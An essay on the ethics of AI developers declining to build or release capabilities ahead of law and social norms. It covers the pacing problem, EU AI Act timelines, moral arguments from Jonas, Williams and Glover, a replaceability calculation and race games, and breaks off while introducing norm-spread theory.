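# Should AI developers decline to build what they could build? The ethics of restraint ahead of law and social norms

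## What it means to decline a capability, and why the choice falls to developers

AI companies often develop a new capability, meaning something a system can do, before any law covers it and before the public has made up its mind. For example, AI "nudification" software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image without that person's consent. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, did not include this practice among its first eight bans, which took effect in February 2025. A 2026 amendment added it as a ninth ban, which took effect that December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Until then, a company with a capable image model could look to older laws on privacy or abuse, but the AI Act left it to decide whether its product would make these images.

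A company practises proactive restraint when it declines to build, release or sell a capability it could provide, before any law or settled social norm requires it to. A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect one another to follow it. In this report, "developer" means such companies and, in older cases, the scientists who make a new technique usable.

Many technologies have gone unbuilt for reasons other than restraint in this sense. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a long list of delayed and abandoned inventions. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. States dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas finds that the causes included cost, infighting and diplomatic haggling, and in a few cases treaties, public pressure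 or real concern about risk. Companies' motives can be similarly unclear, since one that withholds a model may be protecting the public, short of the chips to run it, or both. But unbuilt technologies leave few traces, so people probably underestimate how often someone has held back.

Maas reserves the word "restraint" for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely. That definition is too narrow for AI, where a refusal that lasts only months can still matter.

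### Where a developer can stop

The earliest stage at which to decline a capability is research, where scientists can agree not to run a class of experiment, as molecular biologists did with recombinant DNA in 1974. This keeps the experiments from producing anything dangerous, but it also keeps anyone from finding out whether they would have. At the next stage, a developer can do the research but decline to train the system, or leave particular skills out of its training.

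After training a model, a developer can still decline to release it, though the model could be stolen or the developer could change its mind. It can also release the model only to some people, such as security teams, so they can repair software flaws before attackers learn of them. A company that sells a model widely can refuse certain customers or uses, such as a police force that wants to identify faces in a crowd. This kind of refusal requires the company to give up less than the others do and is easier to reverse, but it works only as well as the company's contracts and monitoring.

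Slowing down applies to all of these. A developer waits longer between models without permanently giving up any capability. AI companies in 2026 call this "pacing".

A developer can make any of these choices unilaterally, regardless of what its rivals do, or conditionally, promising restraint only if rivals verifiably accept the same limit or only if a stated danger sign appears. Unilateral restraint faces the replaceability argument, that someone else will build the technology anyway. Maas names some features that seem to have helped unilateral restraint in the past: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion. These features are weak or absent in AI.

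### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology law call the gap between inventions and the rules for them the pacing problem. The companies' "pacing" is one possible answer to it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines the problem in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Larry Downes states it as a law in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

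The speed of technological change only partly explains why law falls behind. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Marchant points to two faults in the legal system itself. First, legislators write rules for the technology or science of the day. In 1990 the US Congress tied a graduated set of clean-up duties to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required the environmental regulator to keep revising that limit. The regulator revised it in 1997, and the duties stopped making sense. Second, legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over the decades as procedures have accumulated. Sometimes no law is passed at all. Marchant recalls people insisting around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

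Developers are usually allowed to build what the rules don't cover. Tekla Emborg notes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the AI Act presumes low risk, so it imposes no duties for systems outside its defined categories. A capability that nobody foresaw therefore starts out unregulated, and whoever can build it makes the first decision about it.

The standard explanation for why lawmakers don't legislate sooner comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Controlling a technology requires knowing its harms and having the power to change it, and these tend to come at different times. At the start a technology is easy to change, but its effects show up only after people have bought it, scaled it up and rearranged their lives around it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on this point: "When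 change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are visible, companies, workers and users depend on the technology and resist change.

History shows that regulation can work, so this should not be taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety rules and finds many successes. Car exhaust is a typical one. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before the rules caught up, which they could do because the chemistry was familiar even where the engines were new. Civil aviation is another, because the few expert organisations that run it can build in layers of precaution. The article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose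 AI seems to meet all three conditions. Even where rules do catch up later, that counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

Collingridge's argument also bears on where a developer should stop. If it stops at research, the technology is easiest to control, but the developer knows least about its effects. Stopping after the model is built but before anyone outside the company can use it is better, because the developer can test it for dangerous skills while it can still easily withhold it. These tests are much worse at finding what millions of people will do with a model than at finding what the model can do, so Collingridge's dilemma remains for the effects of widespread use.

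### The EU AI Act against the models

The AI Act's dates help show how far law lags behind AI development. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a common measure of progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time.

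*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives task lengths of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate had an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, published in November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main figures, which are a task length of about a work week and a doubling every 3.6 months.

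The legal dates come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | The law | The models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no category for general-purpose AI | ChatGPT does not exist yet |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act, with a chapter on general-purpose models | Chatbots write fluent text and short programs |
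| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin, without fines | METR puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules begin; many high-risk duties due now have a later date | Since May, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours |
| December 2026 | The ban on nudification begins | Faisal reports OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week |
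| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | About eleven work weeks, if the trend holds |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products; the Act is in full effect | About a working year, if the trend holds |

The last two entries on the models are extrapolated from the 3.6-month doubling, a trend that may not hold. The measured horizon grew roughly seventeenfold between August 2025 and November 2026, though METR changed its tasks during that time, so the ratio is imprecise. Over the same period, the EU's main legislative step on AI was to postpone part of the Act.

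The law postponing the EU AI Act's deadline entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to a law firm's note, Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards that companies need to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concludes that they only gave the EU more time.

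The table makes the law look worse than it is, because high-risk duties mostly concern uses, such as sorting job applications, and a hiring tool can be unfair whatever its programming ability. The omission of general-purpose models from the 2021 proposal is better evidence that the law lagged behind the technology. The drafters wrote rules for systems with a single purpose, and general-purpose models arrived while the institutions were still negotiating. Emborg describes the treatment of frontier models as hotly contested up to the final weeks of the talks in December 2023. The EU did add rules for general-purpose models, which took effect four years after the proposal.

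### Public agreement has its own delay

Even a legislature that could pass laws instantly would have to know what to enact. In the introduction to the 2011 book, Andrew Askland observes that law steers behaviour more easily when it reinforces what people already do, and that most criminal law elaborates on basic civil norms. New technology can develop faster than those norms as well as the statutes. Peter French, an ethicist who wrote the foreword, argues that the familiar moral theories run into the same problem as regulators. A utilitarian, for example, cannot tell which choice brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number while nobody knows whom a technology will affect or how.

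The use of a new technology spreads faster than judgment about it. By Emborg's figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. An article in The Bridge (2018) argues that the public itself widens the gap, since many people say that emerging technologies make them uneasy, but consumer demand speeds those technologies along anyway. Inferring public opinion from behaviour will therefore give a different answer from asking people what they think.

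The law can lag behind a technology even when public agreement does not. Nudification violates an old norm against exposing people without their consent, so people could judge it wrong well before the EU banned it. Older norms about snooping concern secrets, so they don't cover an AI system that reads everything publicly available about a person and infers the most private facts of that person's life. Declining to build the inference system is therefore a larger step for a private company than declining to build a nudification tool, because the company has to make a judgment that the public has not yet made rather than apply a standard that most people would recognise.

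### A developer's account of slow institutions

The inference example comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who says that current civil liberties law was not written with such an ability in mind. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the pacing problem from inside the industry. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

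He cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain Anthropic's record. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers, including help with biological weapons, but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen the same problem with its own voluntary rules, where nearly all the effort could go into meeting fixed requirements that turned out to matter little. So it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

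Amodei thinks that stage is over. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill with software flaws showed, in his view, that AI is now strategically important to nations. He wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release it judged too dangerous. He also worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have sole control of AI.

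Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the technology whose speed Amodei describes and would have to live under the rules he proposes. Asking for a power to block his own company's products is at least some evidence of sincerity. But nearly all the remedies in his essay are for governments, and he says little about what a developer should decline to do this year, while slow institutions are only beginning to respond.

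### Is the gap as wide as people say?

Some critics think the legal void is much smaller than this picture suggests. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI at the US federal level alone. Courts have decided many cases on discrimination by algorithms, and regulators can already pursue unfair practices and recall dangerous products. These critics see AI-specific statutes as only one way to govern AI, and often the least efficient.

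Existing law already covers some uses of AI, so we should be suspicious of any developer who claims to work in a lawless space. A hiring system that rejects women is illegal in most places, whatever software it uses. The European Commission accepts that existing legislation gives some protection but calls it insufficient, partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove. Older law also tends to apply after an injury, through a complaint or a lawsuit, and it deals with the misuse of a product but seldom with whether the product should exist. Existing rules therefore limit a developer's discretion over uses considerably, but they do little to limit which new capabilities it builds.

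A different worry is who gains from the claim that law cannot keep up with technology. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, argues that traditional regulation is unlikely to work because innovation is fast and Congress is slow, which makes flexible "soft law", such as guidelines and codes of conduct, the second-best option. An essay on the legal site Lawfare goes further and suggests that doing nothing may be best of all. Both are serious positions, and both suit companies that would rather not have binding rules. Emborg points out that the wider debate is lopsided. Either faster law or slower technology could close the gap, but industry lobbyists have helped to spread the idea that technology cannot be slowed. A developer can hardly make that argument when it can delay its own releases.

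Soft law has a poor record of getting people to keep their commitments. Marchant, who favours it, compiled 634 soft-law programmes on AI with a colleague and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they were carried out. The programmes that work tend to be enforced indirectly. For example, leading journals refuse stem cell papers from researchers who ignored the field's standards. Guidelines also work better when companies gain by following them. Marchant's example of the hard case for AI is a company having to give up a profitable way to manipulate people.

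## The moral case for declining, and the reply that someone else will build it

When neither law nor soft law stops a company from selling a profitable AI capability, the company needs its own reasons to hold back. Writers on the ethics of technology offer four main ones. The capability may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. It may do harm that nobody can undo. Its makers may understand the danger better than anyone else, which gives them a special duty to act. And people should not do work they believe to be wrong. The usual reply to all four is that someone else will build it anyway.

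### Risk without consent

Someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud never agreed to the release of the model behind it. This lack of consent is a stronger objection when the danger could reach everybody. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". She was answering people who thought it disloyal to press friends in the field to slow down. She grants that the question would be harder if the builders felt sure their work was safe and she merely disagreed. But the median researcher in the surveys she cites gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction, and she asks how confident any responsible person can be in that situation. A developer's confidence is also a poor guide because, when several developers judge the same danger separately, the one that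 goes ahead will often be the one that most underestimates it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

A strict rule against imposing risk without consent would forbid nearly everything, including flying planes over people who never agreed to it. Societies deal with this by making airlines satisfy a regulator, who acts on behalf of the people below. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, proposes something similar for AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that if a failure in a private company's safety case could kill everyone, the case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party should have to approve it. AI companies currently do far less than this.

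Refusing to build also harms people without their consent. According to Grace, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. So a lack of consent alone can't rule out building a capability, but it does mean that a developer owes other people more evidence of safety than it would need to satisfy itself. Lack of consent matters most when the people at risk gain nothing from the product, as with the people shown in the fake images that nudification software makes.

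### Harm that nobody can undo

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that modern technology had outgrown traditional ethics. Older moral rules dealt with neighbours living at the same time, and nobody blamed a person for the distant effects of a well-meant act. Technology now has effects that spread across the planet and into the far future. These effects are often irreversible and they accumulate, so later generations act in a world for which past experience is no guide. Jonas therefore makes knowledge "a prime duty". But the ability to predict always lags behind the ability to build, so he thinks people also have a duty to recognise their ignorance. His argument is a moral version of the Collingridge dilemma, published eight years before Collingridge's book.

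Jonas developed the idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984. Its central command, as quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004), is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means looking for dangers early and letting the prospect of loss guide us, because people tend to notice the value of something only when they might lose it. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* quotes his strictest rule, which forbids gambling with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

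Jonas's argument supports regulation more than it supports a single company's refusal. He writes that what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed", and concludes that morality must enter technology through public policy. A developer can still follow his rule while waiting for that policy, but can't claim he thought private refusals would be enough.

A harder problem is that waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die every year whom a safe and very capable AI might have saved. Carlsmith describes a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Bostrom concludes that they should want a slowdown of a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence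 is 99%, because the best length of delay depends on how quickly waiting reduces that risk.

Carlsmith calculates this differently. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence eliminated both these deaths and this risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, based on an average of 40 years left to live, so a delay would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high. He also calls it a glaring moral omission to leave out future generations,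 whose interests count heavily in favour of caution.

Jonas's argument therefore supports delaying a technology that could end human life for as long as the delay is making it safer, but gives much less support to never building it.

### What the people who know most owe to everyone else

Biologists have argued for decades about what they owe the public when their research could help someone make a weapon. Malcolm Dando, a professor of international security at the University of Bradford, told Physiology News that governments and society will not take the danger seriously until biomedical scientists accept "ownership" of it. In Physics World, Amy Smithson, who studies biological and chemical weapons, described meeting people who were trying to make smallpox deadlier and who told her they were doing "cool science". She asked whether scientists have a responsibility, at some point, to "just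 say no".

One argument for declining is that when only a few people can see a danger, only they can act on it in time. This fits AI well, since a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

But Smithson's smallpox researchers presumably knew more about the virus than almost anyone, and they still hadn't been deterred. Experts often love their subject and earn their living from it, so the people who know the most also have the most reason to play down a danger. Knowing how a system works doesn't make someone a good judge of how much risk other people should bear. A duty that comes from knowledge may also be a duty to warn rather than to decline. Dando asked biologists to review and monitor their research, which is much less than asking them to stop it.

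Some AI researchers think instead that people who understand the danger should work at the companies building the technology, because they will make safer choices than their replacements would. Grace is sceptical, because if advanced AI will pursue unacceptable goals of its own, the good intentions of whoever switches it on make little difference. Even so, she says she would very much want to be there and try.

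### George and the keener chemist

The best-known story about this choice comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, a young chemist, needs a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

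Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces, so they should tell George to take the job. Williams thinks that answer is wrong because people build their lives around certain commitments and act on them. If George has to set aside his opposition to chemical weapons because a keener chemist is available, then other people's aims determine what he does, and his own convictions become just one more item in the sum. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

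Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion story, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives from a firing squad by shooting the twentieth himself, and Williams supposes that Jim probably should. In comparing the two cases, he asks how much it matters that the captives are real people standing there, rather than hypothetical or future ones. An AI engineer who joins a project to keep a worse engineer out is mostly protecting future and hypothetical people, so the engineer's position is closer to George's.

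Williams's argument doesn't fit a company well, though. George has one life, which he has built around certain convictions, while a company can replace its managers and change its purpose. It's also unclear what it would mean for a company to be alienated from its actions. The argument applies better to the engineers and executives who would do the work. They can refuse individually, and a developer that loses enough of them can't build much.

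Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, thought Williams gave too much weight to keeping one's own hands clean. In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he argues that if taking the job really would lead to less harm, someone who refuses it keeps a clear conscience while others suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it's her onion, and the onion breaks.

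Glover also thinks that people can overrule a strong moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone who recoils from animal experiments, for example, might come to accept them for the sake of medicine. He also warns against confusing judgments of an act with judgments of the person, since we can admire George for refusing and still think he chose wrongly.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

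The replaceability argument is strongest when a careful developer and a careless rival are close to building the same capability. If the careful one declines, the capability arrives anyway, with less testing and fewer safeguards. The rival also gets the customers and the money, which give it more say over any later rules. The developer that declined can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, because it doesn't have them. Grace reports another version of the argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worries that campaigns for caution will mostly discourage the most careful companies and leave the reckless ones ahead.

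Glover takes this reasoning seriously, using the example of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would be better off without such research but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do it. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a contract killer or running the gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, since someone else can always be found for those jobs too. Most people reject the argument in those cases, but anyone who thinks that only consequences matter will struggle to explain why.

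The most familiar reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover thinks this fails. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the test has to describe the act fully, including the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone accepted weapons work that someone else would otherwise do, and the answer is the same as before. Leaving out what other people are going to do can lead to terrible advice. A country might conclude that it should disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and its armed neighbours could then destroy it.

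Glover has a better answer to developers who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each claims to have harmed nobody, since no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. By the same reasoning, a company that speeds up a dangerous race by a few weeks is responsible for those weeks. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pure replacement case, though, where a rival would supply exactly the missing share.

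For that case, Glover considers side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful work, which a less scrupulous replacement probably wouldn't have done. Refusing on principle also makes the field a little less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and secretly working slowly has less obvious drawbacks, because it's hard to confine constant deception to one part of one's life. Glover admits that these considerations may not outweigh the reasons for taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to accept. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have far more influence by refusing, and a leading AI company is closer to Russell's position.

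Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. A refusal could start a spiral if it makes the next refusal easier, but Glover concedes that we can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go.

Glover's conclusion is still consequentialist. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view as being that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. So a developer that relies on replaceability has to show that its own decision to build truly makes no difference.

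### The argument in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the developer would have to prove. Let Hu be the expected harm, net of benefits, if the developer builds the capability, and Hr the same quantity if a less careful rival builds it. Let r1 be the rival's chance of building if the developer builds, and r0 its chance if the developer declines.

If the developer builds, the total expected harm is Hu + r1 × Hr. If it declines, the total is r0 × Hr. Declining is therefore better when

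Hu > (r0 − r1) × Hr

Suppose that Hu is 10, Hr is 20 and r0 is 0.7, meaning that the rival would do twice as much harm and will probably build if the developer declines. The right choice then depends on r1.

| Rival's chance if the developer builds (r1) | Expected harm from building | Expected harm from declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 14 | Decline |
| 0.2 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 14 | Equal |
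| 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 14 | Build |

Suppose a developer's system would cause 10 units of harm and a rival's would cause 20, and the rival has a 70% chance of building if the developer declines. If the rival's chance would be 50% even if the developer built, declining adds 4 units of expected harm from the rival but avoids the developer's 10, so declining causes less harm overall. If the rival would not build once the developer had, declining adds 14 units and still avoids only 10, so building causes less harm.

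People who use the replaceability argument usually say that the rival is careless and likely to go ahead. Both are true in every row of the table, but the argument also requires that the developer's building make the rival much less likely to build, here by cutting the chance from 70% to below 20%. Few people who make the argument try to show this. If the rival is no more dangerous than the developer, building can't reduce the expected harm, even if it stops the rival completely.

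George's story is hard because there is only one post, so by taking it he would displace the keener chemist. A single government contract can work the same way. But the market for AI models has room for many sellers, and a company rarely abandons a product because a competitor has launched one. The launch may even encourage rivals by showing that the capability works and that people will pay for it. In that case, r1 is higher than r0 and building makes things worse on both counts. A rival may also cut its safety testing to catch up, as in the mathematical models of a safety race.

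The calculation adds the two harms together, which makes sense for fraud or cyberattacks but not for extinction, which can happen only once. It also leaves out timing, since a refusal that fails to stop a rival may still delay it. Carlsmith distinguishes a developer that "burns a lead", using its advantage to do safety work without falling behind, from one that drops out of the race. The first can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts.

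He also estimates how long weaker rivals would take to catch up with a leader that paused. According to a 2024 estimate he cites, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A general pause might slow this progress, while automated AI research could speed it up.

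Developers can also change Hr. A company might argue that staying at the frontier makes its rivals safer, for example because they copy its standards. A company that declines can also make them safer by giving away its safety research. In the bottom row of the table, declining becomes the better choice if that research reduces the rival's harm from 20 to about 14. Grace modeled this in a spreadsheet. In one version, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety but gets half the benefit of the other side's safety work. The best strategy in that version is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first. Grace calls her models flawed and says that plausible changes to the numbers can reverse the answer.

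### When the rival's choice depends on yours

The calculation also assumes that the rival has already decided, but the rival may be waiting to see what the developer does. People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Grace and Carlsmith think the prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model for it.

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the risk of human extinction is 50%. If the other country does, it's 60%. If neither rushes, it's 10%. If the other country is going to rush, you have a strong case for rushing too, because you lower the risk by 10 points and have more say over the world that follows. But if the other country holds back, rushing adds 40 points to the risk, and winning may well not justify that. Each side does best by matching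 the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

Grace has a similar game with explicit stakes. A player loses one unit by building, a lone builder takes ten units from the other player if both survive, and everyone loses ten in a catastrophe. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, each player should do whatever the other does. Below 45%, building is always the better choice, and above 90% it never is. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If everyone loses 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8%, which is within the range that the median researcher gave for extinction. Grace stresses that her numbers are invented, so they can show at most that a race isn't inevitable.

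A stag hunt still goes wrong if the hunters don't trust one another. Carlsmith points out that a developer that assumes its rivals will defect can cause them to do so. He also accepts that some rivals don't believe in the danger. They will rush whatever anyone else does, and wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if offered one.

### What restraint costs

Carlsmith calls the ability to slow or steer AI when safety requires it "capability restraint". He supports it but thinks its advocates should admit its drawbacks. The most obvious is the delay to benefits such as new medicines. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep a pause in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, as some advocates would, because people remain exposed to other dangers in the meantime. A badly designed slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, or let progress build up and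 then reach a society that has had no time to adapt.

Carlsmith also worries that if democratic countries slow down and authoritarian ones don't, the authoritarian countries might gain a lasting military and economic advantage. He thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Even a joint slowdown could have the same effect, by giving lagging countries time to catch up.

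His greatest concern is that restraint could concentrate power. An international pause would need an enforcer, which could be a single shared AI project or one dominant country with the military strength to stop everyone else. Checking that nobody is secretly improving algorithms could require frightening levels of surveillance. National regulation is less worrying because a regulator doesn't have to build the technology it oversees, just as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them.

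These costs depend on the kind of restraint. A company that declines on its own concentrates little power because it forces nobody else to stop, which Carlsmith counts as an advantage of acting alone. But it falls behind developers that continue. A collective pause reduces that loss but requires enforcement. The objection about dangerous concentrations of power is therefore serious against a global pause but weak against a company that decides not to sell one product.

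### Did people dismiss slowing down too quickly?

Grace wrote her essay in December 2022, when many people who worried about extinction from AI barely discussed slowing it down. Her main complaint is that they applied a double standard. They had spent more than a decade on the enormously ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing down as too ambitious because it meant coordinating many people. She says she is undecided about whether any particular attempt to slow AI is a good idea.

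Grace disputes the assumption that valuable technologies are inevitable. She lists several that safety or ethical concerns seem to have held back, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Even when nobody is trying to stop a technology, the economic pressure to develop it can be weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace also argues that a delay can be worthwhile even if it can't last forever, because a couple of extra years give researchers time to work and public opinion time to change.

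Carlsmith makes a blunter version of her complaint. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down. He says their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments and companies at least to develop the ability to slow down if the evidence gets worse. But he rejects the view that people should give up technical safety research and work only for a ban.

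Grace's list is good evidence that societies can hold a technology back. It's weaker evidence that a developer can do so alone, because many of her examples depend on regulators or the threat of punishment. Chinese authorities, for example, imprisoned a scientist who used gene editing on babies. The early recombinant DNA researchers, also on her list, are better evidence of what developers can do by themselves, because they stopped before any law required it.

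## How one developer's refusal can become a norm

A developer's refusal achieves more when it becomes a social norm, which happens when rivals copy it and start to expect it of one another. In the earlier calculation, this lowers r0, the chance that a rival builds the capability after the developer declines.

### What makes a practice a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to do so. Some people comply because they think this expectation is legitimate, while others comply only if breaking the rule might lead to gossip, open criticism or exclusion.

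Both conditions concern what other people do and think, which separates a norm from a habit or a moral rule. People brush their teeth out of habit, whatever their neighbours do. A company that refuses to sell nudification software is acting on a moral rule if it would refuse even if every rival sold it, and following a norm if it refuses because it expects its rivals to refuse too and to think badly of it if it doesn't. The first developer to decline to build a capability can't be following a norm among developers, because none of the others has declined yet.

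Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm changes preferences. Suppose two companies could each sell a harmful but profitable capability. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both sell, each gets 1. If only one sells, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A company that cares only about these payoffs will sell regardless of what the other does. A company that follows a norm of holding back most prefers that both hold back, then that both sell, then that it sells alone, and last that it holds back alone. It therefore does whatever it expects the other to do. The norm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt that Carlsmith described, and the restraint lasts only as long as each company trusts the other to hold back.

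That trust is hard to build because outsiders can see that something isn't happening, but they can't tell whether a norm is the reason. A developer that quietly leaves a capability out of its model gives its rivals no reason to expect restraint. It has to announce and explain the refusal, although the announcement also tells less careful companies what they could build.

People can also get round a norm by avoiding the situations it covers. Bicchieri describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. If AI companies had a norm of letting outsiders test every new model, a company might avoid the tests by calling its new models updates.

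Companies and the public can have different norms. AI companies might all expect one another to test models for skill with biological weapons while most of their customers have never heard of such tests, so rivals, recruits and investors would have to enforce that norm. The public holds the norm against exposing people without their consent, and a start-up that ignores it risks disgust even if no other company objects. Fewer people have to agree to a norm among companies, but the companies can also drop it without anyone outside noticing.

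### From a few advocates to a habit

The best-known account of how norms spread is about governments. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the process into three stages, with a tipping point between the first and the second.

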